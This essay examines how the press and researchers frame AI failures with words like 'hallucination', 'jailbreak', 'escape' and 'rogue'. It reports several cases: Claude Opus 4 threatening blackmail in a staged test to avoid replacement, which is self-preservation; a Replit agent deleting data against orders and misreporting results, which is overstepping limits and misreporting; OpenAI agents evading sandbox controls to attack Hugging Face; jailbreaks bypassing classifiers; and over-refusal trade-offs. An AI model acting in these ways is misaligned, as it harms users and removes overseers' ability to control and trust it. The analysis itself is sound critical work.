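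Models have improved substantially. In November 2025, even the best gave only slightly more right answers than wrong ones, for a net score just above zero (Artificial Analysis, 2025). A year later the top net score was 54 out of 100, even though the testers had removed questions that had become too easy.

There has been less progress in programming. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) measured how often models recommend software packages that do not exist, which is dangerous because a criminal can publish malware under the invented name. The five models tested invented between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they mentioned, compared with 3.6% for the best model of 2024. However, the five included small, cheap models such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-mini, so the strongest models may do better than these results suggest.

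The wording of a question also affects how often models answer falsely. *PhantomBench* (2026) tested six models, several of them small, with questions about things that do not exist. The models made something up 33% of the time when asked what such a thing meant, but wrongly confirmed that it existed only 16% of the time when asked whether it did. So a model can often answer one question correctly and another falsely, even though both depend on the same fact.

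### Hallucination, confabulation or bullshit?

Many critics object to the word "hallucination" because it implies perception. An AI "is not perceiving reality in the first place", according to a commentary from United Nations University. Maleki and colleagues report that psychiatrists also object because the word links software errors to schizophrenia and may add to the stigma of mental illness. The Associated Press has received a request to ban "hallucinate" through its stylebook.

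Some doctors prefer "confabulation", the medical term for filling gaps in memory with invented details without intending to deceive. This is closer to what happened with Kalai's birthday. But "confabulation" is also a psychiatric term, so it does little to reduce stigma. It also still implies that invention is a departure from normal remembering, whereas a language model uses the same process whether or not it has the fact.

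The biologists Bergstrom and Ogbunu argued in *ChatGPT Isn’t ‘Hallucinating.’ It’s Bullshitting* (2023) that chatbots asserting false facts are not "breaking down, glitching out, or hallucinating". The philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater developed the idea in a 2024 paper and in Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*. They draw on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who defined a bullshitter as someone who does not care whether a statement is true. When Macbeth sees a dagger that is not there, his usually reliable eyesight has failed, but they argue that ChatGPT was never trying to represent the world, so it is bullshitting even when it is right.

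"Bullshit" has an advantage here because it covers true sentences as well as false ones. It describes pretraining rather well but is less accurate about finished models, which developers also train to avoid some falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues cite research showing that a model's internal activity helps predict whether its answer is correct, and the *PhantomBench* results also suggest that models contain some information about truth that their answers do not always reflect.

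Hicks, Humphries and Slater also worry that "hallucination" makes people see a mind in the program and blame it instead of its makers or users. This is reasonable, but they offer no experiment to support it. "Bullshitter" hardly solves the problem, because people normally use it for someone who could have cared about the truth and chose not to.

The philosophers Pantsar and Fabry (2024), in *How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes*, reject all three terms. Using Lakoff and Johnson's theory of metaphor, they argue that none of the terms helps people understand the mistakes, and they ask what anyone would lose by giving up mental metaphors altogether. The loss would often be very small. For example, "The chatbot cited six court cases that do not exist" is clearer than any of the three terms and would alarm a lawyer just as much.

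Giving up every mental metaphor would be much harder. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell made a broader complaint in *Science* in 2024. As Critical Studies of Education & Technology's *AI … Minding Our Language* summarises it, much of the field's vocabulary compares AI to a mind, including "neural networks", "machine learning" and "artificial intelligence". Anyone who drops "hallucination" because it makes that comparison should also explain why "learning" can stay.

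One argument for keeping the word "hallucination" is that technical terms drift away from their origins. People understand "computer virus" without thinking of a human illness. Kalai and colleagues use "hallucination" throughout their paper, after noting that it "differs fundamentally from the human perceptual experience". Researchers would also struggle to find each other's work without the term.

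"Hallucination" is an established term, but its definition varies. *Innovation* (2026) describes a standard mathematical framework in which a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates if it produces any statement absent from Wikipedia, even a true one. OpenAI defines a hallucination as a plausible falsehood, which could include the glue advice, but Google's definition excluded it. Researchers and reporters can state in a sentence which meaning they intend. It seems reasonable to keep the word in research and to use it in news stories only with a plain description of what the model got wrong.

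### A passing defect or a lasting incentive?

The mechanism makes confident guessing an alignment problem, even though the model is neither hostile nor broken. Developers and users want true answers and a warning when the model has none. The tests reward right answers and score an honest "I don't know" as a failure, so developers who train for high scores end up with models that guess. Kalai and colleagues describe the tests themselves as "not aligned".

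"Glitch" suggests that nobody chose the behaviour, which completely hides the human decisions behind it. OpenAI itself rejects the idea that hallucinations are a "mysterious glitch". "Hallucination" hides those decisions less, but it directs attention to the model's supposed mind and away from the people who set the test. OpenAI's own comparison, a student bluffing in an exam, also describes the model in human terms, but it is much more useful because readers can easily see that the marking scheme is to blame. The comparison is also convenient for OpenAI, because it spreads the blame over a whole field's tests even though the company itself decides what to reward in training.

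Progress since 2025 counts against calling the problem permanent, but developers have reduced false answers partly by making models decline more often. GPT-5.4-mini refused almost a third of the programming requests in the package study. It had the lowest rate of invented packages per request, because a refusal contains no packages, but the highest rate among the packages it did mention. Few customers would pay for an assistant that declined half their questions, as gpt-5-thinking-mini did on OpenAI's test. Companies will have to keep deciding how much guessing to allow, and they can't settle that with a patch.

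## What do "jailbreak", "guardrails" and "escape" imply about who is at fault?

The word "jailbreak" suggests that the user is at fault, which "glitch" and "hallucination" do not. In a jailbreak, the user is trying to get an answer that the developer trained the model to refuse, whereas a user whose chatbot invents somebody's birthday has usually just asked a question. "Jailbreak" also compares the model to a prisoner, and in 2026 reporters began to describe models that broke out without a user's help.

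### From prisons to phones to chatbots

"Jailbreak" is an American word from 1905–10 for an escape from prison, according to the Dictionary.com entry *jailbreak*. A century later, people used it for removing the restrictions on a phone. A Way with Words' *jailbreak* quotes a blog post of 8 October 2007 announcing that programmers had "finally managed to jailbreak" a version of the iPhone's software so that it could run other companies' apps. Wikipedia's *Jailbreak (computer science)* suggests that the computing term may have started earlier, with Unix operating systems, where a "jail" confines a program or user to some of the computer's files.

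People who jailbroke their phones were altering something they had bought, so it was easy to take their side against Apple. Chatbot users borrowed the word soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Vice's *People are 'Jailbreaking' ChatGPT to Make It Endorse Racism, Conspiracies* dated the practice to that December. In February 2023 CNBC reported that ChatGPT users had found a way to "tap into its dark side" (reposted by Newsio as *ChatGPT’s ‘jailbreak’ tries to make the A.I. break its own rules*, 2023).

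Other reports portrayed jailbreakers more favourably. *Sidestepping ChatGPT's guardrails 'like a video game' for jailbreak enthusiasts* (Metz, 2023) profiled Alex Albert, a 22-year-old student who collected jailbreaks on a website and compared a successful one to unlocking the next level of a game. A month later, *White House is working with hackers to 'jailbreak' ChatGPT's safeguards* (O'Brien, 2023) described plans for thousands of people to test chatbots at a hacker convention, with the companies' agreement. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, the press had applied "jailbreak" to the work of troublemakers, hobbyists and volunteers helping the White House.

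### The prisoner's true self

The prison image suggests that the rules hold back a truer version of the chatbot and that the user sets it free. CNBC's phrase "dark side" implies the same. So does the legal affairs site Lawfare, which described "the bigotry that lurks in the heart of ChatGPT" after its writers got the chatbot to produce hateful material about women and Jews.

This is partly right, because a language model learns from text that contains plenty of bigotry. But the same text contains sermons and cookery books, which the model can imitate just as readily. Albert also used jailbreaks to request imitations of Ernest Hemingway, and thought the results captured Hemingway's concise style better. Those results don't suggest that Hemingway's voice is ChatGPT's true one.

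The jailbreak metaphor also implies that the user caused the failure. In Vice's headline, "people" make ChatGPT endorse racism. IBM's *AI jailbreak* says that jailbreaks occur when "hackers exploit vulnerabilities", but that description fits poorly when the jailbreaker is a student with a newsletter. After their own jailbreak succeeded, Lawfare's writers instead thought that its ease should be "a bit of a red flag for OpenAI".

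A reporter who writes about what users made a chatbot say may be one of those users. In December 2022 the blog Astral Codex Ten described a cat-and-mouse game that followed every corporate chatbot release, in which journalists tried to trick the new program into saying "I love racism".

### A sound car on a dangerous road

"Guardrails" makes a failure sound more like an accident. In the IBM explainer *What are AI guardrails?*, Krantz and Jonker (2025) compare guardrails to highway barriers, which don't slow the car but help keep it from veering off course. The comparison implies that the car is sound and only swerves occasionally, and that the barrier will hold.

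Staff at the digital agency dxw debated the word "guardrails" in *Do we need to stop talking about ‘AI guardrails’?* (2026). Critics of the word pointed out that a road barrier is predictable and that people can see when it is damaged. An AI guardrail may be only a written instruction telling the model to behave, and nobody knows exactly how often it will fail. Defenders replied that motorway barriers also corrode and break, and that the word is too common to replace. The critics have the better argument, because some chatbot users try for fun to break guardrails in every way they can, while drivers don't normally crash into a barrier repeatedly until it gives way.

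Politicians also use "guardrails" to mean laws. In *Leashes, not guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) cite calls by US senators Elizabeth Warren and Chuck Schumer for guardrails on AI. Coglianese and Crum object that a guardrail runs beside a known road and needs no further human attention, whereas AI has many uses that regulators cannot foresee. For example, a law could forbid developers to use racial data, but a model might still discriminate by using zip codes. They prefer a "leash", meaning flexible rules that require companies to keep watching their systems. A leash also makes it clearer who is at fault, since people blame the owner when a dog bites somebody. The comparison is less convincing for a model that talks to millions of people at once, because no owner could watch every conversation.

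The philosopher Kevin Mills (2024) defines guardrails as restrictions that prevent people from misusing a technology, so they restrain the user rather than the technology. He accepts that companies sometimes have a moral duty to impose them, but argues that an unrestricted power to do so is incompatible with proper respect for users.

### Why the behaviour is still there

Neither image explains why jailbreaks keep working. Training a model to refuse certain requests makes refusal more likely but does not reliably remove what the model learned in pretraining. People can also phrase a request in countless ways, so some phrasings will differ from anything the refusal training covered.

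Astral Codex Ten describes an early example, in which the research group Redwood Research tried to train a story-writing AI never to include violence. The training made the AI reluctant to do so, but clever users could always find a way around the training. The programmer Simon Willison noted in *Adversarial Machine Learning* that a 2024 report by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) found "no comprehensive or foolproof solution" to such attacks. In 2026 Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* still called it "probably impossible" to make any model fully resistant.

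Companies therefore add classifiers, smaller AI systems that check a conversation and block anything that looks dangerous. Classifiers also make mistakes, so a developer has to choose between blocking more harmless requests and letting more dangerous ones through. For its Fable 5 model, Anthropic set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless. A user who got slightly past them would still be some way from anything dangerous, but more programmers would have innocent requests refused.

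The failure comes from a weakness in the model as well as from the user's intent. A person who asks a chatbot for help with a weapon is to blame for asking, and the developer is responsible for how easily the chatbot helps.

The word "jailbreak" also conceals how serious a case is. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, told Metz that he had used one to make ChatGPT predict the winner of a basketball tournament. (It chose the wrong team.) At the other extreme, Anthropic imagines a jailbreak that somebody is using to cripple power grids or banks. The company has proposed scoring each jailbreak on four things:

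- how much it adds to what existing tools can do
- how many different harmful tasks it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn into an attack
- how easily other people could find it

Riedl's basketball prediction would score close to zero on the first of these, however easy the technique was to find.

### The jailbreak that took a model off the market

In June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5, the US government barred foreign nationals from using it or its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. The administration feared that hostile actors could "jailbreak" the models, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026).

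Researchers at Amazon got Fable 5 to identify some software flaws despite its safeguards. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the flaws were minor and that other public models could find them too. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read the Amazon paper, went further in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, arguing that the researchers had not bypassed the guardrails, because defenders need such a model to find and fix flaws. She told *The Atlantic* that this was "the model working as intended" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

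Anthropic had an obvious interest in making the problem sound small, and it showed Moussouris the paper, though she says it did not pay her. But Anthropic itself concedes that the technique got past a safeguard. It trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases, and the government lifted the restrictions on 30 June.

The government ban in this case penalised the developer and its customers, not the people who had carried out the jailbreak. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* called it a ban "over a jailbreak", much as a reporter might describe a car recall over faulty brakes. Anthropic also compared the order to a recall, and thought it unjustified.

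There is little evidence that the word "jailbreak" made a minor finding sound alarming, though it may have. The government's letter gave no details of its concern, and officials may have worried about what the model could do rather than about the word. Anthropic did complain afterwards that developers and governments had no agreed way to describe how severe a jailbreak was.

### When the prisoner frees itself

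A month later, reporters used a prison metaphor for an incident with no user to blame. OpenAI models that were supposed to be cut off from the internet during a security test got online and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. CNBC's headline, which appears in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, said the models themselves "broke out of" their training environment, whereas Vice's headline three years earlier had described people jailbreaking ChatGPT.

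Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* similarly described models that "escaped containment" and were "loose on the internet". Reuters, as quoted by Platformer, reported that an agent had left notes on how others could "free themselves" from OpenAI's constraints, but could not establish a link to the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) used drier language, saying that the models "circumvented controls designed to isolate them".

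"Escape" fairly describes where the models ended up. Security engineers have long used "sandbox escape" for ordinary software that gets out of a sandbox, the closed environment where they test it. If "jailbreak" does come from Unix jails, the 2026 reports were closer to its original computing sense than the reports about ChatGPT users.

The word "escape" suggests a prisoner who wants to be free. According to the Center for AI Safety, these models left the sandbox to steal the answers to their test, which makes them more like students who slip out of an exam to look something up. That is still alarming, and the Center reasonably treats it as evidence of misalignment, since nobody had told the models to attack Hugging Face, but it doesn't show that they wanted freedom. Sinha includes "sandbox breakouts" among the metaphors that give software a humanlike drama.

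"Escape" can put the blame on the model or on the company running it, because after a real prison break people usually ask who failed to prevent it. Johannes Klingebiel, a media researcher, told Straight Arrow that OpenAI had presented the model as responsible instead of admitting that the company had messed up its experiment. The security expert Marcus Hutchins blamed OpenAI for reducing the guardrails, using a badly isolated test environment and failing to monitor it closely.

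"Containment" directs more attention to the keeper, because it suggests a hazard, such as a virus or radioactive material, that has no intentions and stays in place only if people keep it there. The newsletter headline *OpenAI's Lab Leak* used this comparison effectively, above an article that emphasized how many days the models had run unnoticed. But "leak" is too passive a word for what happened, because these models, unlike a virus in a laboratory, found and exploited flaws in their surroundings.

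### Who answers for a bypassed safeguard?

The press uses one word, "jailbreak", for the work of people whom companies treat as either helpers or offenders, depending largely on permission and purpose. An OpenAI spokesperson told Metz that the company encourages people to push the limits of its models but may warn, suspend or ban users who keep asking for prohibited content. O'Brien similarly distinguished authorised testers from hobbyists who posted their results online until a company banned them. Anthropic now invites researchers to submit jailbreaks of Fable 5.

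Official terminology is closer to the hostile sense. NIST's 2025 classification has a category called "misuse violations", and Cisco's example of one is attackers bypassing a model's defences to produce harmful output. NIST's 2024 edition put jailbreaking under prompt injection, in which someone plants text that changes how an AI application behaves. Willison called this grouping a mistake. The distinction matters for blame because the user who carries out a jailbreak is the attacker, whereas the user of an application hit by prompt injection is often the victim. NIST probably didn't take its vocabulary from the newspapers, since computer security specialists have called people who bypass defences attackers for decades.

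OpenAI has also pointed to users' conduct in court. In 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued the company over his conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI replied that Raine had broken its terms of use, which forbid users to bypass its safety measures. The family's lawyer answered that he had used ChatGPT as it was designed to be used. The two sides were arguing over whether the user or the product was at fault, which calling a failure a "jailbreak" normally settles in advance.

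When a model breaks out by itself, there may be no user to blame. Hutchins noted that hacking law depends on whether somebody "knowingly" broke into a system, and OpenAI may not have intended to attack Hugging Face. The University of Copenhagen's *AI Safety Newsletter #78* (2026) asks who should be liable for harm done by "runaway" agents. A court cannot usefully punish the agent, so a claim against its developer would probably have to rest on carelessness, such as a badly isolated test or a failure to notice for days that the model was online.

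## How did "rogue" become a word for AI misbehaviour?

When a model does harm without a user's encouragement, reporters often write that it has "gone rogue". The phrase compares the model to a subordinate that has broken away and has its own purposes. Between 2017 and 2025 the press told this kind of story about four very different events: a routine change to an experiment, a colonel's account of a disaster that never happened, a staged test and the deletion of a real company's data.

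### Beggars, elephants and bankers

In the 16th century a rogue was a vagabond, according to *Rogue*, a short column in The Independent. Respectable people assumed that vagabonds were up to no good, and "rogue" soon meant any dishonest person. Shea's *We're Going Rogue*, a Merriam-Webster article, dates the word's use for violent elephants to at least 1835. An elephant might turn violent after being injured or losing its herd.

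The earliest known uses of "going rogue" all concern elephants, and even then people disagreed about why it happened. In 1928 a circus man told a newspaper that "when an elephant goes rogue he never reforms". Three years later the *Dallas Morning News* printed the opposite view, that there is always a reason, which for the elephant it described seemed to be a tusk growing into the cheek. A keeper's view of the cause might affect whether he shot the animal or called a vet.

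The best-known rogue trader is Nick Leeson, whose hidden losses destroyed Barings Bank in 1995. The bank's chairman, Peter Baring, was the first to call him that. He was comparing Leeson to an elephant apart from its herd, and The Independent's column notes that the comparison did not implicate the other elephants. The description was convenient for the bank, which had let Leeson both make trades and run the office that recorded them. Ahmed (2026), in *‘Going rogue’*, a column for *Fortune*, says the word is similarly convenient for AI companies, because the people who build agents seem less responsible if the public believes the agents act autonomously.

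In the 1990s American officials used the term "rogue states" for countries such as Iraq and North Korea, which they accused of ignoring rules that other countries accepted. Unlike an employee, a state has no superior, so the officials also implied that someone was entitled to make these states obey. They usually responded with sanctions and containment.

"Rogue" can describe things that have no motive. The American Heritage Dictionary (2022) also defines the adjective as "operating outside normal or desirable controls", and gives "rogue tornado" as an example of a related sense. An agent that deletes files against instructions is outside desirable controls, so the word fits in this sense. But Higgins (2026), in *There are no "rogue" AI agents*, objects that the word implies the agent independently decided to do something prohibited. Many readers probably understand it that way, since the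 news and thrillers use "rogue" for traders and agents far more often than for things without motives, such as tornadoes.

### Rebellious robots and safety papers

Writers told stories about machines that rebel long before any AI system existed. The 1920 play *R.U.R.*, which gave English the word "robot", is about artificial workers who rise up and wipe out humanity. In the 1968 film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, the computer HAL 9000 kills most of its crew, and in the *Terminator* films, Skynet turns on its makers. All of these machines start out serving people and become dangerous when they stop obeying.

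Researchers who worry about AI catastrophes use "rogue" too. In a hostile account, *Tracing the rogue ideology of the frontier labs to their product choices*, Sam (2026) traces the leading companies' fear of AI "going rogue" to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and the online forum LessWrong, where people argued for years that AI would exceed human abilities and have alien motives.

In May 2023 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio defined a "potentially rogue AI" as an autonomous system that could behave in ways catastrophically harmful to a large fraction of humanity. A month later *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) listed rogue AIs as one of four main sources of catastrophe, alongside malicious use, AI races and organisational risks. It describes how an AI might go rogue through proxy gaming, in which it maximises a flawed measure of what people want, or through goal drift, in which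 its goals change over time.

These meanings differ from the ordinary one. Bengio's definition depends on the scale of the possible harm, so an agent that wiped one company's records would fall far short of it. Proxy gaming doesn't require a machine to have purposes of its own, since the machine may be pursuing exactly the measure its developers chose. So when a researcher uses "rogue" to describe a system with a badly specified goal, a newspaper reader may think the system has rebelled.

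It is unclear from the timing whether reporters took the word from researchers. Bengio's definition and the catastrophe paper appeared within weeks of the first of the two big "goes rogue" headlines described below, and headline writers could also have borrowed the word from decades of films.

### Facebook's bots invent a language (2017)

In June 2017 Facebook's AI researchers published an experiment in which two chatbots bargained over a few objects, such as two books, a hat and three balls. The objects had different values for each bot, and neither could see the other's values. If the bots had not agreed after ten rounds, both scored zero. A bot chose what to write next by simulating how the rest of the conversation might go. Some bots learned to feign interest in an object so they could later pretend to sacrifice it.

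The researchers rewarded the bots for good deals but not for proper English, and the bots drifted away from it. One line began "Balls have zero to me to me to me". Ryan Lowe, a research intern at OpenAI, told The Register (*Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots?*, 2017) that this was a "very general phenomenon", because programs with a narrow task often find a kind of shorthand more efficient. Facebook wanted bots that could talk to people, so the researchers changed the experiment to require English.

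The headlines were far more dramatic. McKay (2017), in *Negotiating chatbots fool users, invent language, raise fears of AI*, quotes one about engineers who "panic, pull plug on AI" and another about whether humans had just created Frankenstein. *The Sun* asked if machines were taking over, and an Australian television channel announced an "artificial intelligence emergency".

*How The Story Of Facebook "Shutting" Its AI After Bots Invent Own Language Unfolded* (Sneha, 2017) traces the story back through several outlets. Most Indian news organisations took it from a wire agency, which cited Tech Times, which linked to the website Inquisitr. Inquisitr had taken the strange dialogue from a July article in the design magazine *Co.Design* and added a comparison with Skynet. The *Co.Design* article had explained that Facebook simply decided to require English. Nobody seems to have checked the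 first source, although each outlet could cite one.

The reports were partly right. Facebook did stop the private language, and a spokesperson said in eWEEK's *Facebook AI Experiment Shutdown Holds Lessons for IT Industry* that it had been affecting the study. Mark Wilson, who wrote the *Co.Design* article, thought the researchers had probably switched the bots off briefly to reprogram them. The panic the reports described was false, and without it, an adjustment to an experiment would hardly have been news.

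### A drone that killed nobody (2023)

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, spoke at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London. According to the society's summary, he described a simulated drone that earned points for destroying missile sites, while a human operator had the final decision. When the operator refused permission to fire, costing the drone points, it killed the operator. After the trainers deducted points for killing the operator, the drone instead destroyed the communication tower the operator used to give it orders.

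No simulation had taken place, although Vice's headline, as it appears in Slashdot's *AI-Controlled Drone Goes Rogue, Kills Human Operator In USAF Simulated Test*, described the death as simulated. On 2 June the society added a notice that Hamilton "mis-spoke" and that the story was a thought experiment from outside the military. An Air Force spokesperson also denied that any such test had taken place and suggested that people had taken Hamilton's comments out of context.

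That excuse is weak, because the society had quoted Hamilton as saying "We were training it in simulation", which does not sound hypothetical. Reporters had good reason to take the story seriously, since a professional society had published the remarks of a named officer in charge of this kind of testing. Still, asking the Air Force before publishing would have avoided a lot of trouble.

"Rogue" is also an odd description of the drone in Hamilton's story, which never stops pursuing the goal its trainers gave it. They rewarded it for destroying missile sites but forgot to reward obedience, which makes the story a textbook case of proxy gaming. The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator Was...* asked why the programmers had only deducted points for attacking their own side instead of making such attacks impossible. An engineer would ask the same question, but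 a reader who imagines a mutinous soldier can easily miss it.

Hamilton maintained that the outcome was plausible and that nobody needed to run the experiment to see this. He may have been right that a badly designed reward could produce such behaviour, but a thought experiment shows only what its author thinks would happen, and a simulation could have produced a result he didn't expect.

### Claude's blackmail test (2025)

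Anthropic's May 2025 report on its model Claude Opus 4 described a test in which testers asked the model to act as an assistant at a fictional company. They gave it access to company emails implying that a new AI system would soon replace the model, and that the engineer responsible for the replacement was having an extramarital affair. They also told the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals.

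Claude often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead. It did so in 84% of runs even when the emails said the new system was more capable and shared its values. According to the report, the model strongly preferred ethical methods, such as sending pleas to decision-makers. To bring out the blackmail, the designers had let it choose only between blackmail and accepting its replacement.

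The BBC's headline was "AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed". TechCrunch wrote that the model turned to blackmail "when engineers try to take it offline", which could give the impression that real engineers had received threats. Both articles explained the test further down and, unlike the drone story, neither needed a correction. But some people read only the headlines, which did not say that the scenario was fictional.

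Critics regard the scenario as contrived. They argue that a program that has learned from novels and films is told of a secret affair and a threat to its existence, instructed to think about its goals, and then writes the obvious next scene. Sam argues more broadly that the leading AI companies expect their models to go rogue and, perhaps unintentionally, work to make that happen.

In a follow-up study the next month, *Agentic Misalignment*, Anthropic's researchers conceded part of this, acknowledging that putting so many important details close together might have created a "Chekhov's gun" effect, after the playwright's rule that a gun on stage in the first act must later go off. They also said they knew of no such behaviour in real use, but they had built the scenarios to find dangerous behaviour before it caused real harm rather than wait for it to occur naturally. They tested 16 models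 from several developers and found that blackmail was not unique to Claude.

In the follow-up, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in about 55% of runs when it wrote in its reasoning that the situation was real, and in under 7% when it wrote that it was probably in a test. If the model were only playing along with an obvious story, one might expect more blackmail when it recognised the story as fiction. However, the researchers did not control what the model believed, so other differences between the runs could explain part of the gap.

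The 84% figure measures how often Claude chose blackmail in a situation built to tempt it, not how often it blackmails people in ordinary use. Similarly, when a car maker drives a car into a wall, the test is useful even though the crash is contrived, but it doesn't show how often the car crashes on the road. The testers had good reason to publish the result, and the critics are right that it makes a misleading headline.

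Later events have strengthened the testers' case. Ahmed describes a 2026 report by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, about an agent that tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. This time the target was a real person, who had to approve the code. The agent created fake identities to pressure them, but they refused. The institute said it had not specifically prompted the deception.

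### Replit deletes a database (2025)

Of the four events, only the Replit deletion damaged anything outside a test. Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a business community for software companies, had spent nine days building an app by giving Replit's agent instructions in ordinary English. According to SaaStr, he had told the agent not to make changes, eleven times in capital letters. The agent still ran a command that deleted records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. It then told him, falsely, that the data could not be recovered.

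Here the word "rogue" came from the customer, Lemkin, who posted on 18 July that Replit "goes rogue during a code freeze". Headlines using the word followed. Tom's Hardware wrote that the platform appeared to have gone rogue and tried to cover up its "misdemeanors". LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* (2025) added that the assistant "went crazy". This case passes both the order test and the citation test for the spread of a word, but reporters were repeating their source, which is the opposite of the direction critics of the press usually have in mind.

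Some of the dramatic language also came from the agent itself. Asked what had happened, it produced text saying that it had "panicked" when database queries came back empty, and Fortune (2025) quoted its apology for a "catastrophic failure on my part" in a headline. Neither statement is good evidence of what happened inside the program, because a language model can write a plausible confession whether or not it is true. This one had just been wrong about whether the data was recoverable.

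According to SaaStr, the agent made the false statement about recovery because it had no access to Replit's internal documents on backups and so could not reliably advise anyone about them. This would make the statement a hallucination rather than a lie. It does not excuse the agent's other behaviour, which LatestLY reported included inventing 4,000 users and misreporting test results.

The deletion was possible because Replit used a single database for both experiments and live data, which Lemkin had not realised. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and said it should never have been possible. The company began automatically separating experimental and live databases, and promised a mode in which the agent could plan without changing anything. These sensible repairs would work whether the agent had rebelled, panicked or misread an instruction.

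The Stack was less sympathetic to Lemkin. It described the app as a hastily built "pet project" and noted that Replit's introductory documentation explained how to undo database changes. That is a fair reason to doubt how much was at stake, but Replit should follow an instruction like "no more changes" whether or not the customer has read the documentation. Lemkin wrote that he understood Replit was "a tool, with flaws like every tool", and he seems to have seen no contradiction in also calling it rogue. This suggests that at least some people use the word as an angry figure of speech rather than a claim about the machine's motives.

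### Did the corrections catch up?

"Rogue" appeared in headlines about both the drone, which never existed, and the Replit agent, which deleted real records. In the other two stories, words such as "Frankenstein" and "blackmail" gave much the same impression. A reader who saw all four could reasonably have concluded that AI systems had been rebelling regularly since 2017.

| Story | What took place | Source of the alarming version | What readers needed to know |
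|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook's bots | A routine decision | Websites retelling a magazine article | Nobody had panicked |
| The drone | An imagined event | An Air Force colonel | There was no simulation |
| Claude's blackmail | A staged test | Anthropic's own report | The company and the engineer were fictional |
| Replit's agent | A real deletion | The customer | The data was recovered |

Corrections appeared quickly but did not stop the alarmed coverage. Dhruv Batra, one of the Facebook researchers, called the coverage "clickbaity and irresponsible" on 31 July 2017, and McKay's rebuttal appeared the same day. The Drum's *BBC debunks spate of runaway AI scare stories in the media* (2017) describes a wave of alarmed articles in British newspapers the next day. One of those newspapers, The Independent, noted in its report that the researchers had not acted out of fear. The scare was memorable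 enough to open *If software is narrative*, a scholarly article on the history of ELIZA.

The drone story had the clearest correction, because its source withdrew it. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* (2023) appeared on the same day as the society's notice, and PolitiFact later addressed a version on Instagram. The War Zone changed its headline and added the denial near the top of its article, but the first sentence still describes a simulated test in which a drone attacked its controllers, and the web address still contains "went full terminator". The society's notice also repeated the phrase "rogue AI drone simulation" while explaining that no such simulation had taken place.

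On 18 July 2025, the day he announced the deletion, Lemkin posted that the recovery had worked after all. However, an AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), lists "permanent data loss". Policymakers may consult such a database long after they have forgotten the headlines.

These examples show that false versions kept circulating after they were corrected, but not how many people believed them. To compare the reach of the reports and the corrections, researchers would need to count how many people read each first report and how many of them also saw the correction. Full Fact mentions one tweet of the drone story that had hundreds of shares, which isn't evidence of a worldwide panic. Still, few people would share a headline like "Facebook adjusts experiment", so the corrections were at a disadvantage.

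## How was the 2026 OpenAI and Hugging Face incident reported?

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, reporters had a much stronger case for calling them "rogue" than they'd had with the imaginary Air Force drone, but they had few facts. OpenAI didn't publish its full account until 26 August, five weeks after admitting that the agents were its own and a month after most of the best-known headlines appeared.

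### A break-in with no known culprit

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), which described an attack "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system" that had reached some internal datasets and credentials. The company did not know which model was involved. It assumed that a human attacker had sent the agents, and suggested that the attacker had used either a jailbroken commercial model or one without restrictions. It reported the attack to law enforcement. Readers commenting on the notice compared the attack to the *Terminator* films, but disagreed about whether it resembled the second or the third.

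Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. The company instead ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, on its own computers.

On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that the attacker was a combination of its own models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could already use, and a more capable research model. OpenAI had been running them on ExploitGym, a test of how well AI can exploit software flaws, with some of its usual safeguards against hacking switched off. It called the event "an unprecedented cyber incident" and described the models as "hyperfocused" on solving the test.

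OpenAI had no legal duty to disclose the incident. Booth (2026) explained in TIME's *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that laws in California and New York require companies to report only AI incidents that risk more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. Booth also wrote that nobody outside the company knew how long the agents had been running, whether they had worked together or what their instructions were. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dodged questions about the incident at a media event on 23 July.

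### What the investigators found

On 26 August OpenAI published a technical report, and two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published their own investigation. According to OpenAI's report, agents in training began leaving notes for one another in a piece of shared software in May, although OpenAI meant most of them to work alone. An internal team saw some of this activity late that month. On 27 June a security alert led staff to the agents' message board, and the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped. After an outage in early July, OpenAI rebuilt the software, erasing the messages, and restarted its tests on 7 July. By the next day the agents had set up a new board.

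Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched used the main message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, which lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face then shut them out. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity in its own systems on 19 July and connected it with Hugging Face the next day.

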